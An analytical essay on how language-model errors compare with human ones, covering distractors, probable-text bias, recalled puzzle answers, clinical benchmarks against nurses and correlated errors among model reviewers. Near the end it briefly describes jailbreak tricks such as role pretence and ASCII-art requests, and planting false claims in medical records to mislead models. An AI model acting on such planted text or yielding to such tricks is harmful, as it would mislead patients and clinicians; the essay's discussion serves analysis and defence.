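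Because the weights must add up to 1, every added token takes some weight from the others. Suppose that one relevant item scores 4 and each distractor scores 1. With 5 distractors, the relevant item gets

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 5e¹) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 13.6) ≈ 80%

of the weight. With 50 distractors, it gets

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 50e¹) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 135.9) ≈ 29%.

Each of the 50 distractors gets only about 1.4% of the weight, but together they get more than the relevant item. These scores are invented to illustrate the mechanism and don't come from a real model. Training can counteract the effect by widening the gap between scores. If the relevant item scored 8, it would keep about 96% of the weight even among 50 distractors. A real model also has many attention heads, which can score the same item differently.

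Dilution of this sort is unlikely to explain the error about Oliver's kiwis, because the problem contains only one irrelevant remark. A high score for that remark is a more plausible explanation. If a single distractor scores 4, it gets as much weight as the relevant item. But the weights would only explain how information about the small kiwis enters the calculation. Why the model *subtracts* them depends on what the rest of the network has learned to do with such information.

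### Measurements of attention

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, gave to distractors in simple arithmetic problems. A typical problem mentions a cat and a dog, then adds a useless sentence about the probability that the cat weighs 325 grams. The model gave far more attention to the distractor when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

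This would be expected if attention to the distractor caused the errors, but the errors could also cause the attention. Once a model has written a step that uses the cat's weight, later steps may refer back to it. Lee and colleagues also point out that a model may attend to a distractor to dismiss it. A better test would be to reduce the heads' weights on the distractor, leave the text unchanged, and check whether the correct answer returns. Studdiford and Lupyan switched off some attention heads, but they used everyday scenes and were not testing added distractors.

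Across several sets of problems, models became less accurate and wrote longer reasoning as the distractor became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so similarity seems to have mattered more than length. Similarity also affects people, who overlook the error when a question about Noah's ark names Moses instead of Noah but notice it when the question names Nixon.

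### More distractors and more errors

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added between 1 and 15 irrelevant quantities to word problems. They generated each problem from a diagram of quantities that depend on one another, so they knew exactly which ones a solver needed. They counted a solution as correct only if every written step was correct. On problems that needed five steps, the accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one irrelevant quantity to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

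They describe the growth in errors as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.49 for Grok-3-Beta on five-step problems. This cannot hold over the whole range. The model was already wrong 57% of the time with one distractor, and fifteen times as many distractors would multiply the errors by 15^0.49 ≈ 3.8, which would put the error rate above 100%. Accuracy still clearly declines as distractors are added.

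People also respond more slowly and less accurately when there are more distractors. Yang and colleagues cite the flanker task, a 1974 experiment in which people had to identify a letter surrounded by irrelevant letters. The number of distractors therefore seems to be another cause of error that people and models share, though identifying a letter is much simpler than solving a word problem.

In the same work, Yang and colleagues scored the choice of quantities separately from the arithmetic. They trained a very small model, with about a billion parameters, on problems without distractors and then tested it on problems with them. It chose the right quantities in 41.3% of problems but got both the quantities and the arithmetic right in only 35.9%. So about 13% of the solutions that used the right quantities contained an arithmetic mistake, even though the arithmetic involved only the numbers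 0 to 4. For a model trained on a mixture of distractors, the figure was about 2%. This suggests that irrelevant text can disturb calculation as well as the choice of what to calculate.

Interrupted students, by contrast, lost their place in the task but did not make more mistakes within the steps. The comparison is loose because an interruption and an irrelevant sentence are different disturbances. An experimenter could make it closer by giving people the same word problems as the models and scoring their written steps the same way.

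### Errors that follow the probability of text

A more general argument for different processes starts from how models are trained. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) propose that researchers can predict a system's weaknesses from the problem that shaped it. They give the example of Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again. These birds do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. Language models mainly learn to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is called autoregression. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

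*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasoning behind this prediction as Bayesian. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model is decoding a secret message, and the coded letters favour the correct but unusual sentence over a common one by 10 to 1. If the common sentence appears 50 times as often in ordinary text, the combined odds favour it by 5 to 1, and the model would wrongly choose it. If the letters had favoured the unusual sentence by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds would still have favoured that sentence by 200 to 1. So a solver that works this way goes wrong only when it is unsure what the input requires.

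McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Well" became "Jryy". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Its accuracy at reversing the order of a list of words was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

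The frequency of the task mattered too. A shift of 13 letters is over a hundred times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, because people use it to hide spoilers and jokes. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the letters were shifted by 13, but when they were shifted by 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

A person who decodes a message letter by letter and miscounts will usually produce a misspelt word. An unrelated sentence in fluent English suggests that the solver filled in likely words where it could not work out the letters. People sometimes guess this way too, for example when they read bad handwriting, but a person with a pencil and a printed alphabet would have little reason to guess when decoding a cipher.

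These are old models, and newer training methods have reduced the problem. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. The model did much better than the older ones on rare versions of tasks, and in the original tests it scored about as well on them as on common versions. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

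A gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. For instance, when all the words began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. In some cases it was equally accurate on both versions of a task but produced far more intermediate text for the rare one. A rare task can therefore remain harder for a model after the errors have disappeared, much as a person may take longer to reach the right answer. Models from 2026 may rarely fail such tests, so these results are better evidence of where errors tend to occur than of how often they occur now.

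The theory needs an extra assumption to explain the kiwi error. Round numbers are more common in text, and GPT-4 was more likely to count 30 letters correctly than 29, so the model should have been more likely to answer 190 than 185. The 185 fits the theory only if subtracting is a probable next step after a remark that begins with "but five of them". This may well be true, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested something similar. However, someone who chooses which probability matters after seeing the answer can explain almost any answer. The evidence for the theory is stronger where McCoy and colleagues made the prediction first, as they did for the ciphers.

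### Familiar answers to altered puzzles

A model may also err by reproducing an answer it has learned. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, changing details so that the usual answer was no longer correct. In a familiar puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each walks in a random direction along an edge. They avoid a collision only if they all go the same way, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they cannot collide and the probability is 0. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

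The wording of this variant is odd, and one model said it read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". A human reader might also assume that the writer had made a mistake. An error on a variant about lions is harder to excuse. In the familiar puzzle, a condemned man must choose between deadly rooms, and the room with lions that have not eaten for three years is safe because the lions are dead. When the variant changed three years to three days, a model still replied that the lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous.

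Models solved nearly all of the original puzzles. On the variants, the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 59.7% right and GPT-4o got 29.5%. However, graders had to mark an answer wrong if it differed in meaning from the official one, even if it was also plausible. In one riddle, a man gets soaked in heavy rain while his dog crosses a river without wetting its fur, and the only accepted explanation is that the dog is bald. The scores therefore probably understate how often the models gave a sensible answer.

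The abstract says that models do much worse than people on the variants, but the paper describes people only grading answers and classifying errors, not solving the variants to provide a human baseline. The paper also infers from wrong answers that models were recalling a stored solution. Fascendini and colleagues have better evidence for this, because they measured how well each model could recite each riddle and linked this to its errors.

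If the model errs because it recalls the usual answer about the ants, its error resembles one that people make. Millière and Rathkopf mention a bilingual child who does badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other intrude. The child knows the vocabulary, and the model may likewise be able to work out the correct answer. A follow-up test could describe the same situation with, for example, three trains on a triangular track, so that the text no longer resembles the famous puzzle. If the model then answered 0, recall had probably been interfering with its ability to solve the problem.

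### Rules applied too widely

Children sometimes make mistakes by following a sound rule where it does not apply. A pupil who has learned to subtract the smaller number from the larger may solve 23 − 7 by taking 3 from 7 and writing 24. The psychologist Talia Ben-Zeev calls such mistakes rational errors, because they follow from something the learner has understood. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) likens the errors of language models to rational errors. The paper argues that a model picks a method according to how a problem is phrased, and applies the wrong one when the phrasing is unfamiliar.

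One study tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four collections of school problems. It scored the grammatical complexity of each problem using a theory of how hard sentences are for people to process. For all five models, the GSM8K problems they got wrong had higher complexity scores than the ones they got right. The results for the simplest collection were mixed.

However, the score only partly measures grammar. One of its three terms is the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs in the problem. For the sentence "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", this term contributes 5 to a total of less than 6. Problems with more such words are usually longer and often require more calculation, which would make them harder however they were phrased. If the score does capture grammatical difficulty, that difficulty probably triggers errors in people too, since the theory behind the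 score is about human readers.

Williamson and colleagues then had a model reword the failed problems to resemble ones that had been solved. In every collection, this led to correct answers on some of them. For example, the Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.4% to 83.3%. But they reworded only the problems that a model had failed, so its score could not go down. Suppose that a model is unsure about 20 of 100 problems and solves each of those half the time, depending on the exact wording. It will fail about ten of them at first. If those ten are reworded, it will solve about five, and its accuracy will appear to rise by 5 points even if the rewording makes the problems no easier. A fair test would also reword the ten it had solved, because it would then fail about five of those.

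The comparison with children is still a useful hypothesis. It predicts that a model's errors will follow a consistent rule, as the pupil's do. Someone who knows the pupil's rule can predict that she will answer 36 when asked for 42 − 18. Similar evidence for a model would be a rule that is inferred from one set of its wrong answers and predicts its exact wrong answers on another set. A correct answer after a question is reworded does not identify any rule.

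### Which remedies work for people and for models

Some remedies make sense only for people. Rest is one, since language models do not tire. The memory-for-goals model implies that a reminder should help people resume a task after an interruption, but a language model that writes out its steps already has a reminder in its input. Other remedies have one version for people and another for language models.

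| Remedy | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Improves recall of ordered lists | Nearest equivalent is deleting the irrelevant text |
| Warning | Many still miss the wrong name in questions like the one about Moses | Accuracy rises by about 5 to 10 points |
| More time or more steps | Helps them see altered pictures correctly | Often helps, but less reliably with distractors |
| Practice with irrelevant details | May explain why surplus numbers cost Dutch pupils so little | Large gains on similar problems, small gains on longer ones |

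A warning is the simplest remedy to try on both people and language models. Shi and colleagues found that telling a model it may ignore irrelevant information recovers part of the lost accuracy. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used longer instructions, which told models to read the puzzle twice, make no unstated assumptions, use no memorised solutions, and check the answer. Five smaller models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 points, but the best of them still failed more than 40% of the variants. Because the instructions were tested together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the warning about memorised solutions.

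Warnings also leave many human errors in place. To compare how much a warning helps people and models, experimenters would have to give both the same problems, with and without the same warning. They should include problems in which the extra clause does matter, because a solver who ignores every odd remark would score perfectly on GSM-NoOp but miss a clause that changes the answer, such as a real discount.

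More reasoning has mixed effects in models. In the tests of altered puzzles, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o failed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 failed, but o3's training also differs in other ways. Lee and colleagues found that when distractors were present, longer reasoning went along with lower accuracy, and they concluded that additional reasoning can make things worse. Part of this pattern could arise because models write more about the problems they find hard, which they are also more likely to get wrong. Setting the length of the reasoning at random would separate these explanations.

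Training with distractors is the most effective remedy in these experiments, but the gains can be mostly limited to inputs like those used in training. When Yang and colleagues trained their small model on problems full of distractors, its accuracy on similar problems rose from 35.9% to 78.0%. On problems that needed more steps than any in the training, accuracy rose only from 13.2% to 18.6%. Training with just a few distractors nearly halved accuracy on these longer problems, to 6.9%. The image classifiers trained on distorted pictures also did poorly on kinds of noise that were not in their training.

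The training objective also seems to matter. Lee and colleagues tried several training methods on another small model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it with distractors written to resemble the question. Its average score was 24.6 before training. Training it to imitate good answers lowered the score to 16.7, while rewarding it for correct final answers raised it to 31.5. Adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised it slightly more, to 33.4. This last method resembles having pupils underline the relevant facts before they calculate. Whether underlining would help people as much on these problems is an open question that would be easy to test.

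The same remedy can reduce errors in both people and language models even if the errors have different causes, just as a brighter lamp helps both a reader with poor eyesight and one with a badly printed book. Remedies that target a particular cause are better evidence. If deleting a model's memory of the famous ant puzzle removed its error, and people who had never heard the puzzle didn't make that error, then recall would be a good explanation for both results.

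### Whether the cause matters

Even if models fail for different reasons than people do, it does not follow that their successes are less real. Thinking so would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. A difference in causes is therefore not enough to show that a model cannot reason.

The counter-reply is that the causes of errors determine where the next ones will occur. A teacher who sees a pupil solve 20 varied word problems can usually predict how the pupil will do on the 21st, because the teacher knows which abilities tend to go together in people. The same 20 successes by a model support a weaker prediction if a different process produced them. For example, in a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters. We would therefore expect a person who can decode such messages to be able to encode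 them too. GPT-4 decoded 51% of probable sentences correctly but encoded only 21% of them. McCoy and colleagues had reason to expect this gap, since encoding turns ordinary English into an improbable string of letters.

The two replies mostly answer different questions. Someone asking whether a model *can* do a task should not care whether it does it the way humans do, while someone relying on the model needs to know when it will fail. But the questions are connected, because Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by how general and flexible it is. A method that decodes a cipher much better than it encodes the same cipher is not very general. In such a case, the cause of the failures does count against the capacity, because it shows how narrow the capacity is. The same objection would apply to a person who could only decode.

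For the kiwi problem, then, the range of problems a model gets wrong matters more than whether its errors are labelled "different in kind". If a model or a pupil misjudged one remark, their other answers would still be good evidence that they can reason about quantities, but a habit of using every number would undermine that evidence.

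## Errors when a model does a person's work

A hospital that wants a language model to answer patients' messages needs to know how many patients would get bad advice from the model, and how many get it from the staff who answer the messages now. It can compare the two without settling whether the model reasons. The staff may be tired, rushed or in the middle of something else, and the hospital can't hire people who never are. The right human benchmark is therefore an ordinary employee on an ordinary shift, distractions included. Marcus's standard, that machines should do what people cannot, is little help here because the hospital has to choose among the options it has.

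The case for using human error as a benchmark is strongest when a model does a person's work, and models sometimes do well on it. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, raters scored answers to written cases from clinicians and several models. For following medical guidelines, clinicians averaged 2.86 out of 5 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. For limiting possible harm, clinicians averaged 3.16 and the models more than 4.25.

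Comparing written answers favours whoever has more time to write. *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?* (Štajduhar, 2026) describes an evaluator who suspected from one answer's length and detail that a model had written it. The evaluator remarked that such an answer would be difficult to write in everyday practice, and gave it the highest rating. If the extra detail helps patients, a hospital should count it as an advantage of the model, since its doctors are unlikely to get more time to write. But a long answer can also impress a rater without being more correct.

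The model must also be tested under working conditions. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* used the records of 80 patients with a narrowed heart valve, for whom a hospital team had chosen between open surgery and a catheter. When models read the original reports, their agreement with the team was poor (kappa between −0.47 and 0.22, where 0 is chance). When they read hand-written case summaries and were given extra guideline knowledge, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.63. These models are old, but if a model needs a person to tidy its input, the cost of using it includes that person's time.

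### Nurses under interruption

*Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2010) contains some of the most detailed data on distraction at work. Over 505 hours, observers watched 98 nurses on six wards at two Sydney teaching hospitals prepare and give 4,271 medications to 720 patients. The observers recorded interruptions and procedural failures, such as poor aseptic technique. The researchers then compared these observations with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

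| Administrations with at least one | No interruptions | Three interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural failure | 69.6% | 84.6% |
| Clinical error | 25.3% | 38.9% |

Nurses' estimated risk of making a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four. Each interruption was associated with 12.7% more clinical errors, and experienced nurses were no less likely to make them.

Interruptions explain fewer of the errors than these figures suggest. Nurses made a clinical error in 1,067 administrations, and 507 of those were uninterrupted. The counts also imply an error rate of 24.7% for interrupted administrations as a whole, slightly below the 25.3% for uninterrupted ones. The raw error rate is therefore higher with three interruptions, but not with interruption in general. Some of that increase may have another cause, because the researchers observed interruptions instead of assigning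 them, as laboratory experiments do. A complicated administration takes longer, so it leaves more time for interruptions and more room for error.

The cause of the nurses' errors matters little to the hospital's choice. The nurses made a clinical error in about a quarter of drug administrations, and a machine for the same job would have to beat a figure like that. But they might not have been nearly perfect without distractions either.

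### Models and untidy messages

For models, the nearest counterpart is a badly written message from a patient. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' questions in nine ways without changing the medical content. Some of the questions came with computer-generated summaries of cancer patients, and others came from a medical forum on Reddit. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered the questions. The researchers checked whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, to come in, or to get a test or other medical resource.

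A model can give different advice when it gets the same message twice. The researchers measured this variation and subtracted it from the figures below, which are in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Changes in advice on managing at home | Wrong advice to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
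| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Reported average for all nine changes | 7.3 | 4.1 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* described the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home. In the paper, that figure counts changes in either direction, and changes towards less care rose by about 4.6 points. Overall accuracy did not change, which implies that the altered messages also removed some errors where a model recommends a visit for a patient who could have stayed at home. The two kinds of error do not cancel out, because failing to recommend a necessary visit does much more harm than recommending an unnecessary one, as Gourabathina told MIT News.

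Someone could set the nurses' increase of 13.6 points (from 25.3% to 38.9%) beside the models' 4.1 points and conclude that models cope better with difficult conditions. But the two figures measure different things:

- A nurse could make any of 12 kinds of clinical error in each administration, while the 4.1 points concern a single yes-or-no recommendation.
- The nurses' rates include all the clinical errors the researchers found. The models' figure leaves out the errors they made on unaltered messages.
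- An interruption disturbs the worker, and a typo changes the material. A nurse who answers messages may face both at once.
- Only about 4% of administrations had exactly three interruptions, whereas the experimenters altered every message in the test.

For a fair comparison, a hospital could have both the model and the nurses on shift answer a week of its messages, typos included. Doctors who did not know the source of each answer could then judge the mistakes.

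### People and models on the same altered cases

The closest comparison so far is *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), in which four similar models and 36 medical students assessed 800 case descriptions, most of them altered. Three students read each one. They were answering a paid survey at about five minutes per case, so the experiment shows how people with some training handle altered text, but not how tired staff handle it on a ward.

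The researchers concluded that changes of gender and style affect models more than people. They based this on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original case reveals about the answer to the altered one. This measure can make the models look less steady than they are, because they almost never recommended managing at home. If a model gives that advice in 2% of cases and never changes its mind, the mutual information is only 0.14 bits, since its answers contain little information to begin with. If people give the advice in half of all cases and change their answer in a fifth of all cases, the figure is 0.28 bits, so they look steadier than the model even though they change their answers more often.

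The students changed their answers much more than the models did when GPT-4 had turned a case into a conversation or a summary. With summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often. The summaries may have left out details that a reader needed. Part of the change could also come from the study design. No student saw two versions of the same case, and the students agreed with one another only moderately, so differences between them can look like effects of the summary.

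A newer benchmark, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), has 6,232 scenarios and compares models with physicians. It too reports that models' recommendations change more when only the patient's gender or tone changes. But the changes in this benchmark seem to risk adding to the clinic's workload, while those in the study with the typos pushed towards less care. So the finding that models are sensitive to how patients write looks firmer than any claim about which way the advice will shift.

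### Whether anyone notices the mistake

Comparing error rates, even well-estimated ones, leaves out what happens after an error. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders raise this objection to treating machine mistakes like human ones. They point out that institutions have had a very long time to learn how to catch human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers, hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments, and bookkeepers enter every sum twice. These precautions work because people err in familiar ways. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, their mistakes tend to cluster by subject, and they often say so when they don't know enough. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random points across all subjects and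 are just as confident when they are wrong.

Their claim about institutions is too generous to hospitals, at least on interruptions. In *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, a randomised trial, nurses in some units wore a vest that asked people to leave them alone. They were interrupted on 15.0% of occasions, against 20.8% for the other nurses, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.350), and the units with vests had started with fewer interruptions. Error rates calculated from the trial's counts were 7.1% of occasions with vests and 6.2% without. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* describes a simulation in which 16 of 18 interrupted nurses made errors when they checked the volume in chemotherapy syringes. With new safeguards, 11 of 19 still did. *Working in a minefield* cites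 reviews that found little or no evidence that measures against interruptions reduce medication errors or harm to patients. Counting instruments may work well because the count has a definite right answer, whereas a lapse of attention is harder to check for.

Some model errors cluster by type of task and by wording more than by subject, so the claim that model errors don't cluster is also too strong. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. The models were consistently weakest at differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms) and better at final diagnosis and treatment. Outside medicine, models also fail more often on look-alikes of famous riddles and on ciphers with improbable answers.

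Such clusters help only a supervisor who knows about them. Doctors usually consider several possible conditions before settling on one, so a supervisor who has seen a model get the final diagnosis right may assume that its list of alternatives is sound too. That would be a reasonable guess about a new colleague. Schneier and Sanders are right that experience with people is a poor guide to a model's errors, even though those errors are less random than they suggest.

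Their point about confidence has better support. A solver is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared how well a ChatGPT model and two experienced intensive care specialists predicted which patients with a certain kind of brain haemorrhage would later lose blood supply to part of the brain. In the main analysis the model did no worse than the specialists, but its confidence score did not reliably indicate whether it was right. The model also gave much the same output each time, so asking it again would probably not have exposed its mistakes. The study warns against extending these results to other models.

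People don't always give a warning either. Students who lost their place after an interruption often carried on without noticeable hesitation, and a nurse who gives the wrong dose presumably doesn't know that it's wrong. The contrast Schneier and Sanders draw holds best for gaps in knowledge, where a person can say "I don't know". When people make slips, they may be as unaware of their mistakes as models are.

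### When reviewers make the same mistake

A common safeguard is to have several reviewers decide by majority. Suppose that three reviewers answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs to come in, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or when all three do:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.0073, or about 0.7%.

If three reviewers are each wrong 5% of the time and always err on the same cases, the majority is also wrong 5% of the time, and two of the reviewers add nothing. Real reviewers fall somewhere between this case and full independence, where the majority would be wrong about 0.7% of the time. If their answers coincide completely in 30% of cases and are independent in the rest, the majority errs in 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.7% ≈ 2% of cases. Three independent reviewers who are each wrong 10% of the time would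 have a majority error of 2.8%, which is lower than the 5% for three reviewers who are each wrong half as often but always err on the same cases.

Evidence suggests that models from different companies do not make errors independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

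These percentages aren't enough for the calculation for three reviewers, because they measure only how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. The calculation also requires the rate at which both are wrong on the same question. Faulty answer keys may also inflate the agreement. If the official answer is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right one and be counted as making the same error.

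The practical consequences are still worrying. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks shared mistakes as correct. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings were closer to one another than to those of trained human raters. Counting only unanimous verdicts made the ratings a worse match for how much the pupils learned. Adding one person to a panel of two models may not help either. If the models always agree, they outvote the person in every disagreement, and the panel is as accurate as one model. Sending every disagreement to further review would be better.

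Human errors are correlated too. Colleagues may have learned the same outdated rule or read the same mistaken chart. More than 99% of the online workers who read about the stew on the table gave the same answer, which was wrong by the experimenters' key. In the MedPerturb experiment, however, the medical students agreed with one another less often than the models did. This disagreement means that patients may get different advice from different people, but it also makes a second opinion more useful.

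A model can also cause many people to make the same error. If one model writes the summaries for a whole hospital and tends to leave out one kind of symptom, doctors who rely on the summaries will often miss it. A second doctor who reads the same summary is unlikely to catch the first doctor's mistake.

### Failures that can be triggered and fixed

People can deliberately trigger an error that a model makes reliably. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which researchers put one invented disease, symptom or test into each of a set of patient scenarios. Chatbots routinely explained the invented item with confidence. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports on a larger study, with nine models and more than a million prompts, which found that models can repeat false medical claims that appear in realistic hospital notes. Someone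 who inserts a false claim into a record might therefore change the advice that follows.

Schneier and Sanders note that many tricks for making a model break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, have long been used to manipulate people. Others would fool no person, such as spelling out a forbidden request in pictures made of typed characters. A story that deceives one nurse may fail with the next, who has other habits and may have heard it before, but a text that reliably misleads a model will probably work on every copy of it. An attacker with access to a copy can also practise in private.

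The same uniformity makes errors easier to fix. In the experiment with invented terms, giving the chatbots a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate sharply reduced these errors. A hospital could add such a line to every copy of its model on the same day, but it would have to train its nurses one by one, including new ones as they arrive. The hospital would first have to check that the warning doesn't make the model treat rare but real diseases as doubtful. A bad update also reaches all copies at once, so the hospital should repeat its tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

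### What the error rate leaves out

The choice between staff and a model can depend on more than which makes fewer mistakes. In an invented example, the staff and the model each answer 1,000 messages, and colleagues check some of the replies.

| Per 1,000 messages | Staff | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong replies that a colleague catches | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong replies that reach patients | 20 | 30 |
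| Of these, missed emergencies | 3 | 1 |
| Of these, unnecessary appointments | 17 | 29 |

The model makes fewer mistakes than the staff, but more of its mistakes reach patients because colleagues are better at spotting the staff's errors. The model still does less harm overall if a missed emergency is more than six times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, as most hospitals would surely say it is. How a model achieves this also matters. In the haemorrhage study, the model gave false reassurance less often because it rated risks more cautiously, and such caution leads to extra appointments.

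Checking also takes time. If a nurse needs five minutes to write a reply and two to check one, the model saves 50 hours of work per 1,000 messages. If a check that catches most of the model's errors takes four minutes, the model saves only about 17 hours. When the hospital compares using the model with having nurses write the replies, it should include the checks the model needs. It should also ask whether nurses will still read carefully after several hundred correct replies.

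Finally, the 20 wrong replies from staff probably come from many people and causes, while the model's 30 may share one cause, such as a symptom that it always overrates. If so, once someone identifies that cause, the hospital can search for the other wrong replies and correct them together. Until then, every patient who mentions the symptom gets the same bad advice.
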